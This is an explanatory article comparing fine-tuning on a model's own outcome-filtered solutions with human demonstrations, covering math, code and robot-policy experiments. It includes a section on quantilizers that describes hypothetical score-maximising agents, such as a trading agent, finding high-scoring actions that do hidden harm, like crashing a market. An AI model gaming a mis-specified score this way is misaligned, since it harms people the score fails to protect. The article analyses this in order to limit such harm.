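# Self-generated filtered samples versus human demonstrations as fine-tuning data

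## The two kinds of training data and the idea of a base distribution

Fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned from a large body of general data and trains it further on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour developers want. An example is usually a question with a good answer for a language model, or a situation with a good sequence of actions for a robot policy (the program that turns camera images and joint positions into movements). People can provide these examples, which is slow and expensive, or the model can produce many attempts and a check can throw out the failures. Researchers have found cases where the model's surviving attempts train it better, and cases where more human data helps more.

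AI safety researchers have proposed the quantilizer, an agent that picks its actions from a distribution its designers already trust. Either of the two sources, human behaviour or the model's own filtered behaviour, could supply that distribution.

### Supervised fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and it produces text by drawing one token, appending it and repeating. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model so that it gives more probability to a chosen target output. For a prompt x and a target made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training pushes down this quantity, the loss:

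loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the t-th target token, given the prompt and all earlier target tokens. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The loss is therefore concentrated on target tokens that the model was unlikely to produce itself.

As Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers use this same loss in the original large-scale training. In fine-tuning, they leave the prompt tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to produce answers and not to predict questions. They also use a learning rate some ten to a hundred times smaller (the learning rate sets how much the model changes at each step).

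The formula does not depend on where the target came from. A demonstration is a target solution or action sequence that a person produced. The model's own samples are outputs drawn from the model being trained or from an earlier version of it.

### One problem, two sets of targets

A problem from the MATH dataset shows the difference. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2021) introduced 12,500 problems from high school competitions, each with a worked solution, including 7,500 for training. In one, the task is to count the different groups of two that Tom can pick from six marbles, three of them yellow and indistinguishable and the others red, green and blue.

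The solution in the dataset splits the question into two cases. Either Tom takes two yellow marbles, which gives one group, or he takes two different colours out of four, which gives six, for a total of seven. To use this as a demonstration, a developer takes the question as x and the worked solution as y, and trains the model to lower the loss on y. The model gets one target, in one person's wording, with however many steps that person chose to write down.

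The other route starts with the model's own attempts at a question. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) drew 32 attempts at each MATH problem, sampling with some randomness so that the attempts differed. A program then compared each final answer with the known one. Hendrycks and colleagues had designed the dataset to make this easy. Every solution puts its final answer in a marked box, and the comparison treats equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. This kind of check is called an outcome filter because it keeps or discards a sample by its result alone. For computer programs, the usual filter is a set of tests, and for a robot it could be whether a cup ended up on the shelf.

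Three invented attempts at the marble problem show that the filter checks only the boxed answer, not the reasoning. The first lists the pairs one by one (red-green, red-blue, green-blue, each of those colours with a yellow, and two yellows), counts seven, and passes. The second treats all six marbles as distinct, gets 15, and fails. The third reasons that there are four colours for the first marble and three for the second, then adds them to get 7. Adding is wrong here, and multiplying would have been wrong too, but the attempt passes. Wrong reasoning does sometimes reach the right answer in practice, and in preliminary experiments Singh and colleagues saw many more such cases when they showed the model the correct answer first and had it produce a solution leading there.

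Suppose 12 of the 32 attempts end with the answer 7. The pass rate (α) is the share of the model's samples on a given prompt that the filter accepts, estimated here as 12/32, or 0.375. Singh and colleagues kept at most ten solutions per problem so that solutions to easy problems, where nearly every sample passes, would not far outnumber solutions to hard ones. With that cap, the marble problem contributes ten targets, all in the model's own style, whereas human demonstration gave one.

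A hard problem may contribute no passing samples. If α is 0.02, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts passes is only about 48%. A human solution is available whether or not the model can find one, which is the clearest advantage of demonstrations for problems far beyond the model's ability.

### Sample, filter, fine-tune

Filtered self-training is the general method of sampling from a model, filtering the samples by outcome, and running SFT on those that pass. Singh and colleagues write the training step as a weighted SFT loss, in which each sample's weight is its reward. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, wrong answers contribute nothing to the loss, and the step reduces to ordinary SFT on the correct ones.

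The solutions that pass the filter are draws from the model's own distribution, conditional on passing. A solution that passes becomes 1/α times as likely as it was before the filter, and one that fails gets probability zero. The relative odds among the passing solutions don't change. If the model reaches 7 by the bad argument half as often as by the good one, the filtered set will have the same ratio, apart from the effects of sampling noise and the cap of ten.

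One round of this is usually called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Lambert describes a broader version that replaces the yes-or-no check with a learned reward model, a network trained to score outputs. Developers generate 10 to 30 or more outputs per prompt, score them all and fine-tune on the best. "Best" can mean the top output for each prompt or the top outputs overall. In Lambert's example, with five prompts and four outputs each, choosing the top outputs overall selects two for one prompt and none for another.

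Expert iteration repeats the loop for several rounds, with the fine-tuned model from each round producing the next batch of samples to be filtered. If the model has improved, it solves some problems that it failed before, and those problems enter the training set for the first time. The name comes from a 2017 method that used search to find better moves than the model's first guess, whereas Singh and colleagues only draw samples. They fine-tune the original model again in each round, changing only the data, to limit how far the model drifts from its general abilities. ReST, an earlier method, continues from the last round's model.

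Data is on-policy when it is sampled from the current model's own output distribution (in reinforcement learning, the "policy" is whatever chooses the actions). In the strict sense, Lambert explains, the data for each update must come from the latest version of the model, though people who collect preference data for language models use the term more loosely, for data from the current family of models. Filtered self-training falls between these two senses, because its samples are on-policy when a round begins but become slightly out of date as the model trains, until the next round replaces them. Human demonstrations are off-policy throughout training.

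### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI safety, proposed the quantilizer in 2015 in response to a worry about agents that maximise a score. A score never covers everything people care about, so an agent that searches hard enough for the highest-scoring action may find one that scores well but does terrible damage. MIRI's summary of the proposal, *New paper*, gives the example of a system tasked with making money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. The crash is a hidden cost, meaning harm that the score does not measure.

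A quantilizer chooses actions using a base distribution γ, a score, and a fraction q between 0 and 1. The base distribution gives each possible action a probability, and the designers assume it is safe to draw from. The agent ranks the actions by score, takes them from the top until their probabilities under γ add up to q, and picks one of them at random in proportion to γ. With q = 0.1, its choice is like a random draw from the highest-scoring tenth of what γ would have produced.

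At q = 1 there is no selection, and the agent imitates γ. As q shrinks towards zero, the agent approaches a maximiser restricted to actions that γ might have taken. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) uses this range to describe quantilization as a compromise between imitating demonstrations and optimising a score.

The proof of the guarantee is three lines long. Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks action a, and c(a) is the hidden cost of a, which is zero or more.

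1. Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action a. The slice had total probability q under γ and now has total probability 1, so each action in it becomes 1/q times as likely. (An action on the edge of the slice gets what is left over, which is no more than that, and everything below gets zero.)
2. Q(a)·c(a) ≤ γ(a)·c(a)/q, since c(a) is not negative.
3. Summing over all actions, the expected hidden cost of the quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected hidden cost of γ.

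For q = 0.1, the bound is 10 times the expected cost of drawing from γ, and for q = 0.01 it is 100 times. The bound is appealing because we can apply it without knowing which actions are harmful.

Suppose that γ takes a disastrous action once in a thousand draws, that this action does 1,000 units of harm, and that no other action does any. The expected harm of γ is then 1. Suppose also, as the worst case, that the disastrous action gets the highest score. A maximiser picks it every time and does 1,000 units of harm. The 0.1-quantilizer picks it once in a hundred draws, for an expected harm of 10, and the 0.01-quantilizer picks it once in ten, for an expected harm of 100. Both values equal the bound, so nobody can tighten it without assuming more about the harm actions do. Taylor also proved that quantilization is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this sense.

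Line 2 uses the assumption that hidden effects are only bad. If some actions had large hidden benefits, these could cancel out the harms of other actions in γ's average, and a quantilizer might then select the harmful actions and not the beneficial ones. Carey shows that when hidden benefits and harms can both be unlimited, only pure imitation of γ keeps any guarantee. Taylor found other weaknesses, including that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

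In practice, nobody can list every action a language model might take. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a site where AI safety researchers discuss their work), describes a shortcut: draw 1/q samples from γ and return the one with the highest score. This doesn't give quite the same distribution, but the ceiling still holds, because the chance that a given action appears among n draws is at most n times its chance of appearing in a single draw.

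The usual measure of how far selection has moved a distribution is the KL divergence. For distributions P and R, it is the sum over all outcomes a of P(a)·log(P(a)/R(a)). It is zero when the two are identical and grows as P puts more probability on outcomes that R makes unlikely. Keeping the top fraction q of samples gives a divergence of log(1/q), which is about 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and 6.6 bits for q = 0.01.

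But KL divergence is an average over actions, while a quantilizer limits how much the probability of each action can rise. Suppose an action's probability rises from one in a million under γ to one in a thousand, and the other actions keep their relative probabilities. The new distribution's KL divergence from γ is less than a hundredth of a bit, but if that action carries all the hidden cost, the expected cost rises a thousandfold.

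### What the guarantee borrows from γ

The 1/q bound limits the agent's expected cost to a multiple of γ's, but it doesn't limit γ's own expected cost. If γ in the example above takes the disastrous action once in 20 draws instead of once in a thousand, its expected cost rises from 1 to 50, and that of the 0.1-quantilizer rises from 10 to 500. At q = 0.01 the disaster fills the whole top slice, and the agent chooses it every time, just as a maximiser would. The theorem still holds in all these cases, but it no longer gives any useful assurance of safety.

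MIRI concedes in its summary that the method "depends strongly" on how designers specify γ. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* states more concretely that one should be able to sample from γ many times without getting a bad output, and adds that nobody knows how to write down such a distribution explicitly. A commenter on the post expected the purely statistical loss of safety from selection to matter much less than the risk that the training distribution was unsafe to begin with. That seems right for moderate values of q, because a tenfold increase in expected harm is tolerable when that harm is nearly zero, while a γ that does serious harm one time in 20 is unsafe whatever the factor.

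Taylor suggested that γ be the distribution of actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. Carey gives a reason to hope that this works, which is that a good teacher may leave a requirement out of the explicit instructions but will still respect it when demonstrating the task. People cannot demonstrate everything, so a practical version needs an imitator, a learned model that predicts what the demonstrators would do. The alternative is to let γ be the distribution of a capable model's own samples, perhaps after filtering them by outcome. Such a filter reweights the distribution much as a quantilizer does, with α in place of q.

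### Training value and trustworthiness

The training value of a dataset is how much more capable it makes a model. Experimenters can compare the training value of self-generated and human data on a given task by fine-tuning one copy of a model on each, then testing both copies on problems neither was trained on. Singh and colleagues did this for mathematics and programming, and the copy trained on the model's own filtered solutions was more accurate than the one trained on human solutions.

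A source's trustworthiness depends on how far sampling from it introduces problems that test accuracy doesn't measure. Judging it therefore requires examining the behaviour itself or having grounds for confidence in whoever produced it.

The distinction hardly matters for the marble problem, since a bad argument about marbles harms nobody. It matters for an agent that trades, administers servers or moves a robot arm near people. A filter that keeps every profitable trading plan will keep one that made its profit by crashing the market. A model fine-tuned on the plans that pass may become a better trader by every measure in the filter while causing crashes more often. Human traders have caused crashes too, so demonstrations aren't trustworthy merely because they come from humans. The frequency of the harm in each source is what matters for γ.

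## The case for training on a model's own filtered solutions

Some researchers hold that, on tasks where a program can check the answer, a model learns more from its own passing solutions than from human ones. People still have to supply the problems and a way to check answers, but on this view they need not supply worked solutions, and a developer who has some may do better to leave them out. Singh and colleagues had human solutions for both of their datasets but left them out of their method's training data because such solutions "may not always be optimal for learning".

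One reason to train on a model's own solutions is that it can supply more of them than people can. The more surprising claim is that the model's solution is a better target even one for one. The usual explanation is that it is closer to what the model already tends to write. Karan, Chen and Du (2026) prove a precise version of this closeness in *Finetuning with Sampling*. Of all the distributions that produce only correct solutions, the model's own filtered distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the model, log(1/α), where α is the pass rate. For the marble problem, where the pass rate is 0.375, this is about 1.4 bits. Experiments are needed to determine whether a closer target is also better to learn from.

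### STaR and rejection-sampling fine-tuning

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran an early version of the loop on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model. They prompted it with a few example questions that included worked reasoning (ten for one of the datasets). GPT-J then made one attempt at each training question, writing out its reasoning and an answer. They kept the attempts with correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process with the new model until accuracy stopped rising. When the model failed a question, they gave it the correct answer as a hint, had it write reasoning that led to that answer, and added the result to the training data without the hint.

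On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday situations, the final STaR model got 72.5% right, or 68.8% when trained without the hints. GPT-J fine-tuned on the bare answers got 60.0%, and GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger, got 73.0% when fine-tuned the same way. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, STaR got 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for answer-only training, even though the model produced usable solutions to fewer than 29% of the training problems.

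In both cases the competing model trained on answers with no reasoning, so these results show that a model's own reasoning is better than none. GSM8K includes human solutions, but Zelikman and colleagues did not train GPT-J on them for comparison. They asked 20 crowdworkers to rank explanations of CommonsenseQA answers, and the crowdworkers were 74% more likely to prefer the model's explanations to human ones. Zelikman and colleagues think this shows how hard it is to get good explanations from people, not that the model reasons at a human level. That difficulty is a problem for anyone who buys demonstrations in bulk.

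In *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022) had models write programming puzzles and attempt them, then used a Python interpreter to discard the wrong solutions. After training on a million of its own puzzle-solution pairs, a model with 2.7 billion parameters solved 20.6% of human-written test puzzles within 100 tries, up from 7.5%. The experiment used no human solutions; even the dataset labelled "Human" paired human-written puzzles with solutions from another model.

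Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) brought human solutions into the comparison in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They first fine-tuned several LLaMA models on the human solutions to GSM8K's 7,473 training questions. Each fine-tuned model then generated 100 solutions to every question. The researchers dropped solutions with a wrong answer or faulty arithmetic, and kept only one of any that used the same equations in the same order. They added the remaining solutions to the human ones and fine-tuned the original model on the combined set. They called this method rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

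| Model | Human solutions only: GSM8K accuracy (%) | Human plus own solutions: GSM8K accuracy (%) | Distinct own solutions per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.9 | 41.7 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 41.6 | 47.5 | 5.19 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.0 | 49.1 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 50.0 | 54.8 | 5.29 |
| LLaMA-33B | 54.6 | 54.5 | 2.78 |

The four smaller models gained five to six points, but the largest did not improve. On average, 88.7 of its 100 attempts at a question were correct, but they contained fewer than three distinct solutions. Yuan and colleagues think that it had overfitted the training questions and that its own samples added little new. When they trained it on the pooled samples of all five models, its accuracy rose to 57.9%.

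Both training sets included the human solutions, so the experiment shows that adding a model's own solutions helps, but it can't show that they are better than human ones. The result for the largest model also raised the possibility that self-training stops working as models improve.

### ReST-EM

Singh and colleagues addressed both points with models from Google's PaLM 2 family. They compared their method, ReST-EM, which trains only on the model's own solutions, with training only on human solutions. They used MATH's 7,500 training problems and 2,342 introductory programming problems from the APPS dataset. In each round, the model attempted every MATH problem 32 times and every APPS problem 64 times, and they kept at most ten passing solutions per problem in both datasets.

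The "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method that alternates between two steps, and it gives a reason to expect the loop to work. Take one prompt, and let p(y) be the model's probability of producing solution y. The pass rate α is the sum of p(y) over all passing solutions. For any distribution q over passing solutions, a standard inequality gives

log α ≥ Σ q(y) · log(p(y)/q(y))

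1. Sampling and filtering amount to setting q(y) = p(y)/α, the model's own filtered distribution. Every term p(y)/q(y) then equals α, so the two sides are equal.
2. Fine-tuning holds q fixed and changes the model so as to raise the right-hand side. The only part that depends on the model is Σ q(y) · log p(y), which is the SFT loss on the filtered samples with its sign reversed.
3. After fine-tuning, the right-hand side is at least as large as the old log α, and the new log α is at least as large as the right-hand side. So the pass rate has not fallen.

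With many prompts, the same argument applies to the sum of their log pass rates. It assumes that there are many samples and that training lowers the loss, and it covers only the problems in the training set.

On new problems, ReST-EM raised MATH accuracy by 5.94 points for PaLM 2-S and by 6.34 points for the larger PaLM 2-L. On APPS it added 5.6 points for PaLM 2-S*, a variant for code, and 6.4 for PaLM 2-L. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains grow with model size, contrary to what Yuan and colleagues saw. But the two models' gains differ by less than a point on each benchmark, and the runs were too expensive to repeat. In another experiment, training on 4,000 questions gave a slightly worse model than training on 2,000, which Singh and colleagues attribute to chance variation between runs. A safer reading is that the gains did not shrink for the larger model, even though it started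 from a much higher score.

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can damage a model's other abilities, so Singh and colleagues also tested the models on tasks outside the training data. Training on MATH improved scores on GSM8K, and training on APPS improved scores on HumanEval, another set of programming problems. PaLM 2-L trained with ReST-EM beat every model in their comparison except GPT-4 on the 2023 Hungarian high school finals in mathematics, which they graded by hand. They found no major loss on any task in BIG-Bench Hard, a suite of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. Starting each round from the original model seems to have helped performance on tasks outside the training data. When they continued from the previous round's model instead, PaLM 2-S* did about as well on APPS but substantially worse on HumanEval.

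Another worry is that self-training only makes a model give its most likely answer more often, without helping it solve new problems. The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the worry were right, the trained model's advantage should vanish as k grows, because the original model would find the same solutions given enough attempts. Singh and colleagues found that PaLM 2-L did better after ReST-EM than before at every k they tried, though its lead was typically largest at k = 1. When they took the most common answer among 64 attempts, it scored 48.82% on MATH, against 44.02% for the original.

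Further rounds brought mixed results. On MATH, PaLM 2-L reached 41% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. To test whether the extra rounds mattered or only the extra samples, Singh and colleagues drew three times as many solutions per problem from the original model, matching the total from three rounds, and trained once. This model reached 40.3%. Sampling from an improved model therefore seems to help, although two more rounds of training gained only 1.6 points over the single round with the same number of samples.

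The second round of expert iteration on APPS made the model worse on both APPS and HumanEval. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, as the expectation-maximisation argument predicts, and performance fell only on new problems. Expert iteration keeps generating new solutions to the same problems. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has about a third as many training problems as MATH.

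### One human solution against one of the model's own

In the main experiments, ReST-EM substantially outperformed fine-tuning on human solutions, especially for PaLM 2-L. Singh and colleagues admit that this comparison was "not entirely fair", because it used up to ten model solutions per problem but only one human solution. They therefore ran a matched test on the MATH questions for which they had at least one correct model solution, about 5,000 in all. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on the human solution to each question and another on one of the model's own correct solutions, picked at random. The copy trained on the model's own solutions still scored higher. The full method, with many solutions per question and several rounds, raised the score again.

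The matched test is the best evidence for training on a model's own filtered solutions. Both copies of the model were trained on the same questions and the same number of solutions, so the number of solutions cannot explain the difference between them. The solutions could still differ in length, and longer solutions give the model more tokens to learn from.

The choice of questions also favours the model. The test excluded about a third of the MATH training questions because the model had no correct solution to them. A question with a pass rate of 0.1 has only about a 3% chance of producing no correct solution in 32 attempts, so most of the excluded questions must have been ones the model solved less than one time in ten. The test therefore doesn't measure the effect of human solutions on the questions where they would help most. It also covers only one dataset and one family of models.

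Singh and colleagues then tested whether a model benefits from solutions written by another model. They fine-tuned the smaller PaLM 2-S on solutions from PaLM 2-L, a method called distillation. Training on just one of these solutions per question beat training on human solutions, even though the human set covered more questions. This partly answers the objection about excluded questions, at least for the smaller model.

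With several solutions per question, PaLM 2-S also performed better after fine-tuning on PaLM 2-L's data than on its own filtered samples. Singh and colleagues think this is because the larger model had solved more of the questions. So the experiments are clearer evidence for using model-written solutions over human ones than for using a model's own solutions over those of a stronger related model.

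### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

These models are now old: Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, solves 53% of a standard MATH test set before any fine-tuning, well above what PaLM 2-L achieved after three rounds of ReST-EM. In more recent experiments on mathematics and code, training directly on human solutions still works less well, but none of these experiments is a clean test of training on a model's own samples.

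Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison in *Shape of Thought*. They had Gemma-2-27B write 64 solutions to each training problem and randomly picked a correct one where there was one. They fine-tuned smaller models on either these model-written solutions or human ones, using MATH, GSM8K and MBPP (a set of short Python tasks). In some runs, they also had Gemma-2-27B paraphrase the human solutions without adding detail.

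| Fine-tuned model | Test | Human solutions (%) | Correct solutions from Gemma-2-27B (%) | Paraphrased human solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | MATH | 17 | 23 | 20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | MATH | 30 | 34 | 37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | GSM8K | 29 | 38 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 39 | 58 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | MBPP | 22 | 29 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MBPP | 40 | 49 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MBPP | 28 | 47 | 46 |

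Training on model-written solutions gave better results than training on human solutions in every comparison. The human solutions barely helped on MATH, where Gemma-2-2B scored 17% after training on them, the same as it had scored with no training and four worked examples in the prompt. The scores are the best each model reached at any point in training, so they are all somewhat too high. The training sets for GSM8K and MBPP were also small, at 594 and 354 problems.

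A larger model wrote the solutions, so this experiment resembles Singh and colleagues' distillation test more than their matched test. The paraphrases, which express a person's mathematics in a model's wording, were the best training data for Gemma-2-9B. That result is harder to explain by a simple preference for model-written reasoning.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, used a stronger model, Qwen3-4B, and harder problems from OmniMath, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level questions with human solutions. They trained only on questions the model got right less than a quarter of the time. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions raised its score from 59.2% to 62.1% on the 2024 AIME, an American competition, but only from 46.7% to 46.8% on the 2025 AIME. On BeyondAIME, a harder set of 100 problems, its score rose from 30.5%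 to 31.3%. These gains are much smaller than PaLM 2's on MATH.

Fine-tuning directly on the human solutions did substantially worse than fine-tuning on the model's own solutions, but the model wrote some of its solutions after reading the first 80% of the human one as a hint. It solved 5.85% of the 4,428 questions only with these hints, after failing in all 64 of its ordinary attempts.

Wu and colleagues followed the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps sampling and a checker rewards its correct answers. The model finished highest on BeyondAIME, at 40.3%, when it started from the mixture, which used human solutions as hints. It finished at 38.3% when it started from its own unaided solutions, slightly below the 39.8% it reached without fine-tuning first. A gap of one or two points on 100 problems is weak evidence, but the model's own filtered solutions gave no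 lasting advantage there.

People may also find it hard to write the kind of text that current models learn from. Reasoning models work through a problem at length, trying approaches and checking them before they answer. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) describes an attempt to bring out this behaviour in Qwen2.5-32B by fine-tuning it on human-written solutions. The attempt failed even after the researchers revised the solutions over several rounds.

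*Third Eye* (Dutta, Sneha and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent match to the test with one solution each. They studied very small updates to Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. In each update, the model trained for 50 steps on its own correct solutions to two problems from GSM8K or MBPP that it had previously failed. In a control experiment, they replaced these with the datasets' reference solutions to the same problems. They scored each model by its average change in accuracy on the task itself, harder or different problems of the same kind, and general knowledge. The models trained on reference solutions scored 11.56 points lower, with a confidence interval from 8.64 to 14.45.

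Dutta and colleagues warn against concluding from this large difference that reference solutions are inherently inferior. The reference solutions had 41–61% as many tokens as the models' own. After training on them, the models wrote shorter answers and made more syntax errors in code. For Llama, the share of programs with such errors rose from 1.66% to 18.55%. The same objection about length applies to Singh and colleagues' matched test, so it would be worth repeating with solutions of equal length.

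Training on their own solutions didn't improve these models either. Even after Dutta and colleagues had picked the best of three candidates, the average change was close to zero (+0.02 points) after one update and −1.76 points after a second. The training set had only two problems, compared with thousands in ReST-EM, so this result doesn't refute ReST-EM. It does mean that a model's own solutions can be better training data than human ones because they harm performance less, even if they don't improve the model.

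The recent experiments support a narrower claim than the original one. For models of up to about nine billion parameters, on mathematics and short programs, training on a correct solution in a model's words usually works better than training on a human's solution to the same problem. There is less evidence that the solution should be in the words of the model being trained, and most of it still comes from experiments on PaLM 2.

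Developers often use expert iteration for the simpler reason that human solutions are scarce. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) train models to turn descriptions of programming problems into formal specifications in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Writing such specifications takes expertise, and the two existing expert-written collections they cite have 161 and 189 problems. Wang and colleagues used other AI models to generate and check specifications for 3,037 problems, then used expert iteration on problems from the competition site Codeforces to bring the training set to about 19,500 samples. Their filter keeps only outputs that compile, pass their tests and are approved by other language models.

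Expert iteration, one of several methods used, enlarged the training set before reinforcement learning began. Fine-tuning on this set, followed by reinforcement learning, raised the share of test problems that Qwen3.8-27B could specify correctly within four attempts from 14.3% to 84.3%.

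## The case for training on human demonstrations

Filtered self-training works only if the model sometimes succeeds and its successes can be identified. The main argument for human demonstrations is that people can often supply solutions to the many tasks that don't meet both conditions. There is also direct experimental support from robotics, where a few extra demonstrations have often improved a policy more than hundreds of its own successes did.

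### The coverage limit

A filter can only select from what the model produces, so a more accurate filter doesn't help when the model produces no correct solutions. This is the coverage limit. Suppose a geometry problem is easy once you draw one extra line, but the model draws that line in only one attempt out of 100,000. The chance that 32 attempts include a solution is about 0.03%, and a better-than-even chance would take about 69,000 attempts. In practice, the problem contributes nothing to the training set. With PaLM 2, this happened for about 2,500 of the 7,500 MATH training problems.

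A person who sees the line can write down the solution, and SFT can train on it. The few tokens that introduce the line add about 11.5 to the loss, as much as 110 tokens that the model predicts with probability 0.9. Much of the training signal therefore comes from the one step that the model was missing.

Expert iteration can sometimes get around the limit if training on easier problems makes extra lines more likely in general. Having a human solution also doesn't guarantee that the model will learn from it. In Wu and colleagues' olympiad experiment, human solutions were more useful as hints than as direct training targets.

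Filtering self-generated samples also requires a way to check them, which some tasks lack. A program can grade a solution to a MATH problem by its final answer, but an essay or a folded shirt has no final answer to check. A developer can train a second model to judge the results, but any bad samples it wrongly accepts then enter the training set. Robotics researchers have measured how large this problem can be.

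### From laundry to rigid objects

Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024), in *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, tested filtered self-training on robots, which robotics researchers call autonomous imitation learning. They trained a policy on demonstrations people gave by steering the robot, let the policy attempt the task, kept the successful attempts, and trained a new policy on both those and the demonstrations. They wanted to test this on useful household tasks, but had to abandon several before they could run a proper comparison.

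They ruled out folding laundry at the start because a policy needs a great many demonstrations before it can fold varied clothes at all, and a robot cannot easily return a heap of clothing to a suitable starting state. They tried folding a single sock in half instead, and after 250 demonstrations the policy succeeded about 30% of the time.

Mirchandani and colleagues had trouble automatically checking whether the robot had folded the sock correctly. Simple rules based on the sock's shape and area gave false positives and false negatives about 20% of the time. A classifier trained on 200 demonstrations and about 700 hand-labelled attempts still had a validation error of 10–20%. In one common failure, the robot folded the sock twice into a Z shape, which is hard to recognise in an image without depth information. They switched to a shorter, stiffer sock and a table with more friction, but still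 encountered ambiguous cases.

Suppose the classifier mislabels 15% of successes and 15% of failures, and the policy succeeds in 30 attempts out of 100. The filter then accepts about 26 of the successes and 10 or 11 of the 70 failures, so nearly three in ten of the folds accepted as successes for the training set are failures. This contamination gets worse as the success rate falls, so it is worst for the policies that most need more data.

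Hanging an oven mitt on a hook was easier to check, because the colour of a few pixels near the hook shows whether the mitt is there. But this time the environment drifted. A fixed policy's success rate fell significantly over several hundred attempts in one day, then recovered after the mitt was left unused for several hours. Mirchandani and colleagues suspect that repeated handling slightly deformed the cloth. Anyone retraining the policy on such a day could easily mistake the drift for an effect of training.

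The mitt also had to be reset between attempts. About once in every 100 attempts, it got stuck under the hook or fell out of the robot's reach, so the researchers tied a string to it that let the robot pull it back. Even a 1% failure rate in resetting means a person has to keep watch. The researchers limited the main comparison to rigid objects, which are easier to check and reset. Much of the human labour that autonomous collection is meant to save had moved into preparing the task.

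### Seven tasks with the obstacles removed

The comparison covered two tasks on a real robot, hanging a roll of tape on a hook and putting a nut on a peg, and five in simulation. The whole study included more than 10,000 real-world evaluations and over 100 hours of autonomous data collection. For each task, Mirchandani and colleagues trained one policy on a small set of demonstrations, a second on that set plus the first policy's successful attempts, and a third on a larger set of demonstrations. For the second policy, the table gives the results with the larger of two batches of successful attempts.

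| Task | Few demonstrations: success (%) | Same demonstrations plus own successes (%) | More demonstrations, no own successes (%) | Number of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square nut on peg (simulated) | 15.5 | 16 | 44.5 | 10, then 50 |
| Soup can in basket (simulated) | 16.5 | 45.5 | 54.5 | 2, then 5 |
| Book in caddy (simulated) | 40.5 | 33 | 51.5 | 2, then 5 |
| Stacking bowls (simulated) | 50.5 | 54 | 83 | 2, then 5 |
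| Red mug on plate (simulated) | 58 | 82.5 | 79 | 2, then 5 |
| Tape on hook (real) | 44 | 46 | 80 | 20, then 50 |
| Nut on peg (real) | 44 | 64 | 53 | 50, then 100 |

On average, the policy's own successes raised the success rate by about 10 points, and the extra demonstrations raised it by about 25. The contrast is clearest for the tape, where 320 successful attempts by the robot added two points and 30 more demonstrations added 36. In four of the simulated tasks, the larger set contained only three more demonstrations.

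With the mug and the real nut, however, the policy's own successes helped more than the extra demonstrations. Each real-world figure comes from 100 trials, so its margin of error is roughly ten points either way, and the nut result could be chance. The table also compares amounts of data, not hours of work. Mirchandani and colleagues judge that collecting a few more demonstrations is a better use of a researcher's time, counting the work of resets and checks, but they did not quantify the effort each approach takes.

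More rounds of collection mostly helped little. For the real nut, the success rate rose from 47% to 57% after one round and fell back to 46% after the second. For the simulated square nut, with 50 initial demonstrations, it dropped from 44.5% to 35% over four rounds. The policy got better at moving the nut but worse at the full task, which includes fitting it over the peg. Mirchandani and colleagues think small variations in the robot's movements built up from round to round and mattered most at the peg, where the fit is tight.

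The soup can is a clear exception. A policy that started from only two demonstrations improved from a 16.5% success rate to 45.5%, 60% and then 78% over successive rounds of filtered self-training. A policy that started from five demonstrations reached 84% after one round and then stopped improving. So filtered self-training can replace demonstrations on an easy enough task, though three extra demonstrations saved about two rounds of self-training.

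Changing the details of the method made little difference. Mirchandani and colleagues varied the balance between human and robot data, fine-tuned the old policy instead of training a new one, and gave more weight to unusual situations. They also tried a form of reinforcement learning that uses failures as well as successes, and it did no better than adding the successes. They suggest there was too little data to learn from camera images which actions were good.

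### Data from the places where the robot fails

One of their experiments illustrates the coverage limit. They recorded the starting positions from which the robot had failed, then collected human demonstrations and the robot's own successes near those positions. The human demonstrations improved the policy more than the same number from random positions did, but the robot's successes were no more useful than its successes from anywhere else. A person can demonstrate the task from positions where the policy fails, whereas the policy's own successes add only attempts it could already complete.

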